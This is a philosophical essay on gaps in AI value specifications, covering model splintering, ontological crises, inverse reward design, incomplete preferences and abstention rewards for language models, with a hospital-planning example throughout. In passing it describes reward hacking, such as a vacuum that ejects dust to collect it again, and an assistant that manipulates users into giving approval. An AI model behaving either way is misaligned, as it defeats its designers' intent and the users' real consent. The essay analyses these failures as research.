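Armstrong traces these situations to "model splintering". On episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he explained that a model splinters when the concepts behind a goal break down, and that "concept extrapolation" means extending the goal to the new situation. Sometimes this is trivial, as when a car comes in a new colour and is still a car. Physicists had to revise the concept of energy when they accepted relativity, but the new concept was a clear successor to the old one. The concept of temperature has two successors. One is a quantity that physicists define from energy and entropy, and the other is the feeling of being hot or cold, which neuroscientists study. Someone who had valued "warmth" before the split would have to work out which one they cared about.

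Armstrong's team built a small version of this problem for machines. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". As long as the word and the expression always match, the examples don't show which one the reward depends on. Once the AI can change the text, the two may no longer match, and Armstrong wants the AI to notice this and propose both interpretations.

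Splitting a concept in two matters more when the concept carries value. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. A psychologist who says they lack "true happiness" may only mean that two concepts describe people better than one. If an AI whose goal is to promote happiness adopts the same definition, it may freely sacrifice these people's happiness to other goals.

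Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that advanced AI will itself cause such splits. Suppose designers train an assistant to get users' consent, by which they mean explicit approval. The assistant later becomes part of users' lives and builds such a rapport that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. They have then consented in the sense of giving approval, but not in the sense of making an unmanipulated choice. Spizzirri thinks retraining can't fix this, because the new training data would still use the old concept.

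This example gives the domain view little support. Most people who heard how the assistant had obtained approval would probably say it wasn't what they had meant by consent. If so, their values already favoured one side of the split, and the specification left that out. Plan C is a better example because people who know all the facts might still disagree about how many patients it has.

Armstrong himself believes that people's values can be extended safely to extreme new environments, and he regards how hard this would be as mostly a question for experiment. He denies that human values have a "true essence" waiting to be found, but he thinks some extensions are better than others. His example is votes for women. The people who declared that "all men are created equal" didn't intend this, but others reached it from that declaration by a fairly direct line of argument.

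### Ontological crises

*Ontological crisis*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. If her aim in life was to do God's will, that aim may no longer make sense, which is more than becoming worse at achieving it. She has to rebuild her preferences around a different picture of the world.

Peter de Blanc described the same problem for machines in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them. The agent's utility function takes arrangements of atoms as its input, so it has no output for the states in the new model.

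A commenter replied that an agent of this kind would never have the crisis. If its utility function and initial beliefs use the same concepts, it can't abandon those concepts. It will either become increasingly confused or describe its new observations in the old terms, and either way its utility function still applies. This seems right for that design, but the confused agent isn't much of an improvement, since it gives definite verdicts about a world that doesn't exist. De Blanc wanted agents that can replace their models because he thought an agent with a fixed model would not be very powerful.

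He solves this by translating each new state into the old model and scoring the translation. If *U* is the old utility function and *φ* takes new states to old ones, the utility of a new state *x* is *U*(*φ*(*x*)). The translation can be uncertain. If *φ* gives a new state a 50% chance of corresponding to each of two old ones, its utility is the average of their utilities.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns there are five squares.

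A program looks for *φ* by searching for translations that let each model simulate the other. It starts from a square in the new model, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of a step to the right, and translates that result back. It then compares this with the new model's prediction. It does the same for steps to the left and for what the agent would see, then repeats these comparisons in the other direction. The program measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the translations with the smallest total. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so de Blanc ran it ten times from random starting points. The table shows his best result and the scores it implies for his goal and for another goal, standing on the second square from the left.

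| New square | Corresponding old square | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the method gives the intuitive answer of standing at the right end. This case is easy because both corridors have a right end that the agent can see.

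The method can go wrong with the other goal. In the old corridor, the second square is both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, square 2 fits the first description and square 3 fits the second. The old goal didn't distinguish between these descriptions, because they referred to the same square. The method still gives square 2 a score of 1 and square 3 a score of about 0.5. These scores reflect how well the two models predict each other, which is not evidence of what the agent or its designer cared about.

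The translation also loses more for the middle square than for the end squares. If the program translates an end square into the old model and back, it returns to the same square almost every time, but it returns to the middle square only about 28% of the time.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He also suggested viewing the problem as one where the agent has a single model, with utilities for only some of its states, and must generalise to the rest. In the terms used earlier, the agent would have a partial function and need a completion.

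Some completions seem to have no right answer. One commentator on the paper imagined a robot that is risk-averse about a resource X, so it prefers a guaranteed amount of X to an even chance of twice that amount. The robot then discovers a previously unknown resource, Y. The commentator thought there was no right answer in advance about how cautious it should be with Y. The designer would have to give the robot further preferences about how to extend its existing ones, and someone would have to choose those further preferences.

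### Too many ideal selves

Even if the planner's present values don't cover plan C, they might come to cover it if she knew everything relevant and thought about it for long enough. But Joe Carlsmith's essay on idealised values questions whether such a process has a single result.

One of his reasons is that the order of reflection may matter. Suppose the planner will read a treatise arguing that memories make a person who they are, and will also visit a ward full of running copies. If she reads the treatise first, she might see one man twenty times on the ward. If she visits the ward first, she might see twenty people and later find the treatise absurd. She ends up with the same information either way, but she scores plan C at 10 in the first case and 200 in the second.

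Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who reads it will be glad of the change. Normally we could ask whether her new belief is true to help decide whether the novel has shown her something or brainwashed her. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, the result of idealisation determines what is valuable for her, so there is no independent truth to check the result against. She needs to know which process of reflection counts as ideal.

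He considers three ways to settle this. The first is to look for a process that is best whatever the person's attitudes are, such as giving her full information. But she could know all the facts and still not know how much weight to give a simple moral principle when it conflicts with her intuitions. The second is to use the process she actually endorses. But she may be torn between several, or trust the wrong one. The third is to use the process she would endorse if she were idealised, which is circular. It also rules out too little, because someone could brainwash her into approving of the brainwashing.

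The philosopher Horne reaches a similar conclusion about reasons for action, using an imaginary agent called Greenie who wants health, good relationships and intellectual stimulation, and above all wants to protect the environment. She could become a conservationist, a marine biologist or a banker who invests in green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and likes her colleagues. If one ideal version of Greenie can appreciate all these lives, she may find them equally attractive and have no way to choose. If no single mind can appreciate them all, Greenie has several ideal selves who disagree, and some will find each other repulsive.

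Nobody has run such a process, so these are arguments about what could happen. Carlsmith accepts that different paths might converge, but he guesses that individual people's reflection would be fairly sensitive to where it started. He also points out that his possible ideal selves could disagree on some things and still agree about a lot. Few of them would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they can, so doing either would still be a mistake by his own standards.

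Both philosophers leave the remaining disagreements to the actual person. Horne argues that she is completely free to decide which ideal self to give authority to, and Carlsmith thinks that at some point she is creating her values rather than discovering them. If they are right, the planner's standard may have no figure for plan C until she chooses one. If a formula returned 200 before then, that figure would have no basis in the standard, even if she later settled on 200.

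### Many answers and no answer

These arguments suggest that our values have too many extensions rather than none. Suppose the planner could end up as any of three ideal selves. The first counts each copy as a full patient, the second counts each as half a patient, and the third thinks plan C has only one patient.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Second self | 50 | 40 | 100 |
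| Third self | 50 | 40 | 10 |

They disagree about whether plan C is better than plan A. But they all rank plan A above plan B, and they all think plan C is better than treating nobody, which would score 0. The planner's values therefore still apply when a plan involves copies. They settle some comparisons with plan C and leave others open, so their domain is more accurately described as a set of questions than a set of situations.

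An agent can make some use of several answers. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that where our values have several possible extensions, we might take a conservative mix of them and accept that we'll never "learn" anything more. This is sensible, but someone still has to choose the mix. If the planner judges each plan by its lowest score, she picks plan A, whose lowest score is 50, compared with 40 and 10 for the other plans. If she uses the average, she picks plan C, which averages about 103.

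When a value function gives no answer, there is no answer to mix. For example, someone who insists on all four conditions in the theorem Eckersley presented cannot consistently extend her values to worlds P, Q, R and S without giving up one of the conditions.

### Whether wrong verdicts come from outside the domain

The stronger claim is that a value function's wrong verdicts are mostly about cases it was never meant to cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest account of how this could happen. It describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function includes no penalty for lava, and the robot may drive straight into it.

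Their proposal was to treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, and only in the environment she had in mind. They assumed that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function the better the behaviour it produces there, by her own true standards. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*),

where *V* is the average true value of the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it follows the written reward, and *β* measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The training environment has no lava, so *V* is the same whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the fact that she gave it no penalty, and it should stay exactly as uncertain as it was before.

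Suppose the robot can take a route of four steps, one of them across lava, or a detour of eight steps. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and the robot treats −10, 0 and +2 as possible values for crossing lava.

| | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −14 | −4 | −2 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses the middle column and crosses the lava. If it gives the three values equal probability and maximises the average, it still crosses, because the short route averages about −6.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that averaging discards the uncertainty their method was meant to preserve. They had the robot compare worst cases instead, so here it would take the detour.

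"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid world whose maps had no lava in training and 5% lava in testing. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method still helped in a harder version, where the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the robot then had to infer the designer's intended reward, and how uncertain to be about it, from behaviour planned on those categories instead of the raw readings.

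The method has a drawback: a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer further questions to be key. Later work developed this idea. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pointed out that a designer might truly want a reward that she could not have written down. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the system asks the user about states where it is very uncertain.

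Plaut makes a more general version of the argument in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. His example is a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. In its new home, a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with the robot's training, so learning better from the same data wouldn't help. The designer could add vases to the training, but she will always leave something else out. Plaut concludes that the robot should notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help, and he has tested whether agents can do this.

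In both examples, the specification fails to cover a case that the standard does cover. Alice has a firm opinion about lava, and the robot's owner knows whether she wants her vase broken. Inverse reward design assumes a true reward that covers lava. Asking Alice would settle the question, but the hospital planner might have no answer about plan C. The lava and vase examples therefore support the claim that specifications are reliable only within a domain, but they leave open whether the same is true of values.

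Plaut also argues that many safety failures are failures of this kind. A system that behaved badly in training presumably wouldn't have been deployed, so if it behaves badly later, the likely cause is some difference between the two environments. He mentions pneumonia detectors that did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it couldn't identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. The argument has some force, but it applies only to failures that remain after testing. If engineers fix a hundred errors on familiar cases before release, those were still wrong verdicts inside the domain. Plaut accepts that some such errors also survive testing, because they are rare, because the tests were poor, or because somebody found them and chose not to fix them.

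### Wrong verdicts on familiar cases

Some value functions are wrong even about the situations they were written for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a well-known example, a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again. If its reward is the amount of dust collected, picking up the same cupful ten times scores higher than cleaning the room once. This happens with ordinary dust on an ordinary floor, which is the situation the reward was written for. Alice would say this ranking is wrong, and she would have said so before she built the machine.

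A defender could reply that the designer never imagined a vacuum cleaner ejecting dust, so this case was outside the domain too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this kind of failure, called reward hacking, in a similar way. In their simulation, two sensors' readings always match in training but conflict in the test over what is lava. This account may fit some reward hacking. But if every wrong verdict counts as proof that the case was outside the domain, the claim is true by definition and explains nothing. Testing it requires defining the domain before looking at the errors. If the domain is "household floors", the vacuum cleaner's reward function is wrong inside it.

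Amazon's recruiting tool is harder to explain as a failure outside its domain, because the women whose résumés it marked down were the sort of applicants it was built to rate. More training data of the same kind would have reinforced the fault. Spizzirri similarly argues that the people who rate chatbots' answers are inconsistent and easy to influence, and that a model trained on their ratings learns these flaws.

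Researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour distinguish two problems that the stronger claim conflates. The first is that several goals can fit the behaviour equally well, as with the robot and the vase. The second is that the researchers may have made a false assumption about how behaviour reflects goals. For example, the hospital's software might assume that patients who miss appointments care little about their health, when many can't get time off work. It would then undervalue treating them, and records from another thousand ordinary patients wouldn't correct the error as long as the software kept the assumption.

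## The case that every crash is a misspecification

Suppose the hospital's software leaves the score for plan C blank, and the planner funds plan A, which is at the top of its list. The dying patient gets no copies. The same would have happened if the software had scored plan C at 10. On the deflationary view, the blank field and the low score are the same kind of event, because each leads to a decision that is either right or wrong by the hospital's standard.

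### The argument in steps

The view rests on an argument about systems that have to act:

1. A system that has to act always does something, even if that is to do nothing.
2. A value function with gaps, together with whatever the system does when it reaches one, therefore makes up a complete policy, which is a rule that settles what the system does in every situation.
3. People can judge that policy by the standard, as they would judge any other behaviour.
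4. If the system does what the standard requires when it reaches a gap, nothing has gone wrong. If it does something else, the specification, including its rule for gaps, has given a wrong verdict.
5. Every crash is therefore either harmless or a misspecification.

The argument doesn't depend on what caused the gap. The Pasadena game has no expected value, but someone who gets the chance to play it still either pays or walks away. If two clauses of the hospital's policy conflict over plan C, the program may apply whichever comes first. The argument is about what Rudner and Toner call the revealed specification, meaning how a system behaves in use, and a system in use always does something, even where its value function gives no answer.

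An acting system almost certainly has a complete policy, but that policy consists of actions rather than verdicts, which are scores or rankings. A planner who funds plan A may think it is better than plan C, or she may have no idea how they compare and have to fund something by Friday. The argument also assumes that the standard covers every case in which the system acts, which some of the earlier examples give reason to doubt.

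### What programs do with a missing score

The argument is most convincing for software, where somebody can look up the rule for missing scores. Suppose the hospital's program enters 0 whenever it can't calculate a score. Plans A and B score 50 and 40, and plan C gets 0 and comes last, so the planner funds plan A, as she would have done anyway.

The next year, the hospital has to cut its budget, and some copies are already running. Closing the eye clinic would lose 50 patient-years, so it scores −50, and closing the rehabilitation unit scores −40. Switching off the copies has no score, because the register still has no rule for them. The program enters 0, which is now the highest number on the list, and recommends switching them off. If there are twenty copies with ten years left each, and each counts as a patient, switching them off should score −200, which makes it the worst option. If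 they all count as one patient, it should score −10, and the program has made the right choice by luck.

The zero isn't the only way to fill the gap. The table shows what the hospital would do under five different completions.

| Rule for a missing score | Choice among treatments | Choice among cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 0 | Fund plan A | Switch off the copies |
| Enter the average of the other scores | Fund plan A | Close the rehabilitation unit |
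| Rank the option last | Fund plan A | Close the rehabilitation unit |
| Rank the option first | Fund plan C | Switch off the copies |
| Stop the program | Fund nothing | Cut nothing |

Each of these is a complete policy, and each can be wrong. The first three agree about the treatments, so the planner could use the program for years without learning which one it contained. With the zero, the program's choice also depends on where somebody happened to put zero on the scale. Subtracting 100 from every score the program can calculate leaves plan A ahead of plan B, at −50 and −60, but moves plan C from last place to first.

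Engineers have met this fault in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert. Many of these programs infer a reward for each step and add up the rewards until the episode ends. Everything after that counts as 0 by default, although nobody chose that value. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that this default produces two opposite errors. If the inferred rewards are always positive, the system avoids finishing, even when its task is to reach a goal and stop. If they are always negative, it tries to finish as soon as possible, even when its task is to stay upright.

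*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for these programs, includes a very small version of the problem. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode early. In one task every step earns +1, and in the other every step earns −1. With ten steps left, continuing is worth 10 in the first task and −10 in the second, while ending the episode is worth 0 in both. A program that has wrongly learned a negative reward for every state quits early in both tasks. It does badly on the first and very well on the second, where its error happens to match the goal.

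Researchers have disagreed about how to fix this. Kostrikov and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, marked the state after the end with an extra label and had the program learn a reward for it from the expert's behaviour. *Addressing reward bias* objects that if much of the expected reward comes from reaching the end, the program may not distinguish the expert's route from any other route that ends the episode. *SQIL* (2019) keeps the implicit zero. In its experiments, the zero neither helped nor harmed the method much, either in tasks where ending is always bad, such as walking without falling, or in tasks where success requires ending, such as landing on a target.

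These cases fit the deflationary view well. An expert who is walking doesn't want to fall over, so the standard determines how bad it is for the episode to end, and the missing score is an omission. The engineers treat this omission as a bias in the reward, that is, a misspecification.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a general model of objectives that leave something out. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the objective she gives a machine includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine can raise the attributes in its objective by taking resources from the others. They proved that, under certain conditions, continuing to optimise such an objective eventually makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. A hospital formula that counted patient-years but not the nurses' sleep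 would have this fault if the program could keep adding shifts.

A formula like that never crashes, since it gives every staffing plan a score. Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so a deflationist can describe the omission as another gap that somebody filled with a 0. The model supports this description because it gives the person a utility for every combination of attributes, which means only the machine's objective is incomplete.

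### An exchange about human values

Whether a person's own values can have gaps is a harder question, and a 2018 discussion contains the main deflationary replies. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that machine-learning systems are known to make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them, and on inputs unlike their training data. Dai saw no reason to think that human value functions would be free of similar problems.

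A commenter asked what this could mean. An image classifier is wrong when its output differs from people's judgments or from the facts. But a person's values can't differ from themselves, and if the aim is to align a machine with those values, they are the ground truth. The commenter accepted that values might be inconsistent or might fail to match an objective morality, but considered these separate problems.

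Dai answered that our value functions probably "only 'make sense' in a small region of possibility space" and behave randomly outside it. Dai added that it didn't seem right to treat the random part as someone's real values and try to maximise it. The commenter compared this to a partial function and saw why it would be worrying if an AI brought about some strange state that happened to get a high random score, but then made three objections.

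One objection was that "arbitrary" means having no further reason, which is also true of anything a person values for its own sake. Dai replied that values a person learned as a child about familiar situations, or values with a deep philosophical justification, still seem less arbitrary than values she has because cosmic rays once hit her brain. Dai thought values that came from random extrapolation were more like the ones caused by cosmic rays.

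The commenter also doubted that people's values are random about alien situations, and expected to be indifferent between two such situations. An argument that changed the commenter's mind would probably do so by changing a belief about the facts. Even a familiar choice, such as whether to spend money on education or healthcare, may be hard mainly because nobody can predict the results. Dai answered that values apply to our mental models of the world and not directly to the world, so we can't evaluate a situation at all if it is too alien for us to model.

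Finally, the commenter asked by what standard a random ranking could be wrong, since it would be correct according to the value system that produced it. Dai suggested that we might learn through philosophical reasoning whether there is a right way to extend the more sensible parts of our values, or whether there is an objective morality and what it implies about alien situations.

Dai described two failures. A value function that behaves randomly outside a small region still gives verdicts, though they are either unstable or invented, while a mind that can't model the situation gives none. The reply about mental models also doesn't cover plan C, since the planner can picture twenty running copies clearly and still not know how many patients they count as.

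The commenter's last objection is also a problem for the deflationary view. If a person's values can't be wrong by their own standard, then a random verdict about copies is neither a misspecification of her values nor any other kind of failure. Calling it a misspecification requires a standard outside her present values, such as her considered judgement, and that standard has to cover the case of copies.

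Another commenter questioned how small the region is. They expected people's quick intuitions about value to go badly wrong outside current environments, but didn't think it was obvious that explicit reasoning would too. Dai replied that explicit reasoning can still be wrong very often in the short or medium run, and that it may have its own adversarial examples, such as persuasive but false arguments. The commenter agreed on balance, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in.

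### Whether a missing ranking is a tie

If the commenter is right about indifference, the planner's standard ranks plans A and C as equals, and a formula that leaves plan C blank omits a tie. The small-improvement argument, used earlier with the lawyer and the clarinettist, counts against this reading. If the planner still can't rank plan C against plan A with one extra patient-year (A⁺), then plans A and C were not tied.

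Elliott Thornley (2023), a philosopher who works on AI safety, uses the same test in *There are no coherence theorems*. An agent who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. An agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. He therefore rejects the argument that an agent must have complete preferences because it "has to choose something". The agent might choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. The same objection applies to the deflationary argument. The hospital always does something with its money, but that doesn't show that it ranks what it does above, below or level with the alternatives.

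The test can give a false result when differences are too small to notice. Someone judging only by taste may prefer three lumps of sugar to one but be unable to tell one lump from two, or two from three. She is indifferent between a cup with one lump and a cup with two, and adding two lumps to the first cup doesn't make her prefer it to the second. Her choices follow the same pattern as the planner's, even though her preferences have no gap.

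This explanation is implausible for the planner when the improvements are larger. If she has no idea how to count the copies, plan C could be worth anything from 10 to 200 patient-years, and she may be unable to rank it against ordinary plans worth 20, 50 and 150. These plans can't all be tied with plan C, because they aren't tied with one another, and nobody could overlook the difference of 130 patient-years between the smallest and the largest.

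Philosophers also disagree about what the argument shows if it works. Chang (2002) used it in *The possibility of parity* to defend her fourth relation, being on a par. Boot holds that it supports Raz's view that the options are incomparable. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that it can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better than". None of these readings helps the commenter much, because the planner doesn't have a definite tie that the software left out under any of them.

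The commenter also suggests that the difficulty is ignorance of the facts, and this is sometimes right. The planner might not know whether the copies are conscious, and finding out might settle everything. We can test this by imagining that she has learned every relevant fact and asking whether she is still stuck. The facts might well resolve her choice between education and healthcare, but disagreements about personal identity suggest that she could still be stuck on plan C.

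### Whether gaps cost their owner something

A deflationist could accept that people have gaps in their preferences and argue that they shouldn't. If rational preferences are always complete, then the standard, properly understood, always has an answer. The usual argument for completeness is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own preferences. The stamp collector's circular preferences made a money pump possible, and gaps seem to do the same.

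Suppose the planner has funding for A⁺, worth 51 patient-years. Somebody offers to swap it for plan C. She doesn't rank A⁺ above C, so she may accept. He then offers to swap C for plan A, worth 50. She doesn't rank C above A, so she may accept again. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with 50 patient-years when she could have kept 51.

Thornley replies that she doesn't have to make both swaps. He recommends a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She has given up A⁺, so she refuses plan A and keeps plan C. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she didn't prefer plan A to plan C. He argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

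In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson constructs a version that is harder to escape. In the hospital example, the planner starts with the plan worth 51 and will get up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. She knows this in advance and reasons backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | New plan | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Plan C, but each copy runs for nine years instead of ten | She can't rank it against 51, so she might accept or refuse |
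| 3 | Plan C | Refusing might leave her with the nine-year version, which is worse, and can't lead to anything she prefers to plan C, so she accepts |
| 2 | An ordinary plan worth 49 | Refusing leads to plan C, which she can't rank against 49, so she might accept or refuse |
| 1 | An ordinary plan worth 50 | Refusing might leave her with 49, and can't lead to anything she prefers to 50, so she accepts |

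She accepts the first offer and gives up a patient-year that she could have kept by refusing all four.

Thornley's policy seems to work here too. If the planner refuses 50, she will not later take 49, and if she refuses plan C, she will not take the nine-year version. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to plan C or to her original 51, and neither is worse than 50, so she has no reason to take 50. Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether the options she has turned down should affect what she does next. Gustafsson thinks they shouldn't, because they are gone by the time she reaches a later offer, and caring about them is like caring about a sunk cost. He devotes a chapter to arguing against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. Thornley thinks that agents with gaps have good reason to remember what they turned down, because this keeps them from losing anything and never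 conflicts with their preferences.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness quite reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a realistic situation in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. This is a fair challenge to a prediction about advanced AI, but it has less force against the claim that a hospital planner has a gap in her preferences, because she can be useful without having a view about copies.

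Gaps in preferences may cause other problems. Suppose someone has no exchange rate between apples and oranges, and can choose between one of each and a coin toss for three apples or three oranges. The toss gives her one and a half of each on average, so on the usual treatment of gaps, which evaluates gambles with a set of utility functions, she should prefer the toss, even though she prefers neither of its possible results to one of each. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that conflicts of this kind are hard to avoid when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. It concludes that we should keep the gaps and give up independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which is better.

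Even a successful money pump would not make the planner's gap a misspecification. It would give her a reason to rank plan C, but not to rank it in any particular place, since a score of 10, 60 or 200 would protect her from the trades equally well. Gustafsson suggests that having a preference only requires a disposition to rank the options when comparing them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. If the planner has such a disposition, her standard already covers plan C. But if her ranking would depend on which book she had read first, it is less clear that she has one.

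### Putting a price on not answering

Developers of language models have started to give silence a score deliberately, as the hospital's program did by accident. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model abstain at any step of writing an answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward that the developer chooses. The model should stop when its chance of finishing with a correct answer falls below that reward, so if abstaining earns 0.3, it should stop when the chance drops below 30%.

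Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being correct is *p*, answering has an expected reward of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

This is below 0 when *p* is below 50%, so the model does better by abstaining whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The 50% threshold follows from scoring abstention halfway between a right and a wrong answer, so nobody has to write it into the program.

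Other schemes let the developer choose the threshold. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − *τ* for a correct answer and deducts *τ* for a mistake, so an answer with probability *p* of being correct is worth *p* − *τ* on average. In every scheme, the threshold is the difference in score between abstaining and answering wrongly, divided by the difference between answering correctly and answering wrongly.

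| Scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov and colleagues, with a reward of 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| The scheme Pan and colleagues start from | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, with *τ* = 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 85% |
| Kalai and colleagues, with *t* = 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

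Pan and colleagues think that a fixed reward for abstaining is too crude, because it is the same for easy and hard questions. They have the model try each training question eight times, estimate *p* from the attempts that gave an answer, and set the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2*p*. This reward is 1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded. The threshold stays at 50%, since 1 − 2*p* is greater than 2*p* − 1 exactly when *p* is below a half, but the incentive is stronger on either side. Using this reward directly lowered the model's accuracy slightly, so they adjusted a later stage of the training calculation instead. In a single training run, the adjusted method gave a modest gain over the fixed reward, deciding better when to abstain on 17 of 31 sets of test questions.

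These schemes apply the deflationary argument almost literally. They treat abstaining as one more action with a score, so a model that abstains too often or too rarely is making an ordinary mistake. *Knowing When to Quit* also contains a small completion, in its training penalty for straying from a reference model. The penalty was undefined for abstaining because the reference model never abstains, so Davidov and colleagues calculated it only for the other actions.

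But these studies concern factual answers, not values. Davidov and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the result, although they also tested their method on avoiding toxic language. Pan and colleagues trained only on questions with known answers. The calculations use the probability *p* that an answer is correct, so there has to be a correct answer. If nothing makes 10 or 200 the right score for plan C, the planner has no *p* to compare with a threshold. The test questions used by Pan and colleagues do include a "subjective" category, in which a model should abstain because the question has no single right answer. But the people who wrote those questions had already decided that abstaining was correct, and that judgement can't come from the reward of 0.

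### When nobody's values settle the case

The deflationary argument succeeds when the standard supplies a score for the plan. If the planner would score plan C at 200 and the program leaves it blank, the patient loses his copies just as he would if the program had printed 10, so the program, including its rule for blanks, can reasonably be called misspecified.

If her standard doesn't rank plans A and C, the program's ranking of A above C is neither right nor wrong. A deflationist can reply that she may still have views about procedure. She might have no figure for plan C but be certain that an empty field shouldn't determine whether the patient gets his copies, and that the software should ask her. By that standard, the default of 0 is a mistake. This reply extends the argument to many cases where her standard doesn't rank the outcomes. It fails when she has no view about procedure either,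 for example if the software asks her, she can't decide, and the money must be allocated by Friday.

The argument also groups together faults that need different repairs. In each of the following cases, the hospital funds plan A.

| What led to plan A | Repair |
|---|---|
| The planner would score plan C at 200, but the register has no rule for copies | Add the rule |
| Two clauses of the policy conflict, and the program falls back on plan A | Decide which clause gives way |
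| The planner has no view about copies, and the program falls back on plan A | She makes up her mind, or chooses a fallback deliberately |
| The planner would score plan C at 10, and the program does so | None |

Cases that need different repairs can still lead to the same actions. A deflationist might answer that a complete policy covers every situation, so the actions would differ somewhere. Often they would, as the two budget decisions did for the rules that filled in missing scores. But suppose the planner is undecided about whether plan C is worth 10 patient-years, 200 or something in between, and the program funds the ordinary plan whenever that range leaves the ranking open. It will fund plan C only against ordinary plans worth less than 10. A formula that counts all the copies as one patient does the same in every choice between plan C and an ordinary plan. If the planner later decides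 that each copy is a patient, she only has to enter her decision in the program with the fallback, but somebody has to find and correct the wrong count in the formula.

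## Ways to state the difference formally

A formal statement of how two programs differ when they fund the same plans has to describe the programs as well as their choices. Mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists have several tools for this. A tool helps with the dispute if it can distinguish a crash from a wrong verdict without assuming that every question has a right answer.

### Two functions with gaps

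Let *f* be the specification and *s* the standard, and treat both as partial functions that take a plan and return a score. The domain of *f*, written dom(*f*), is the set of plans for which *f* has an output, and dom(*s*) is the set for which *s* has one. For any plan *x*:

- *f* crashes at *x* if *x* is not in dom(*f*).
- *f* is misspecified at *x* if *x* is in both domains and *f*(*x*) ≠ *s*(*x*).

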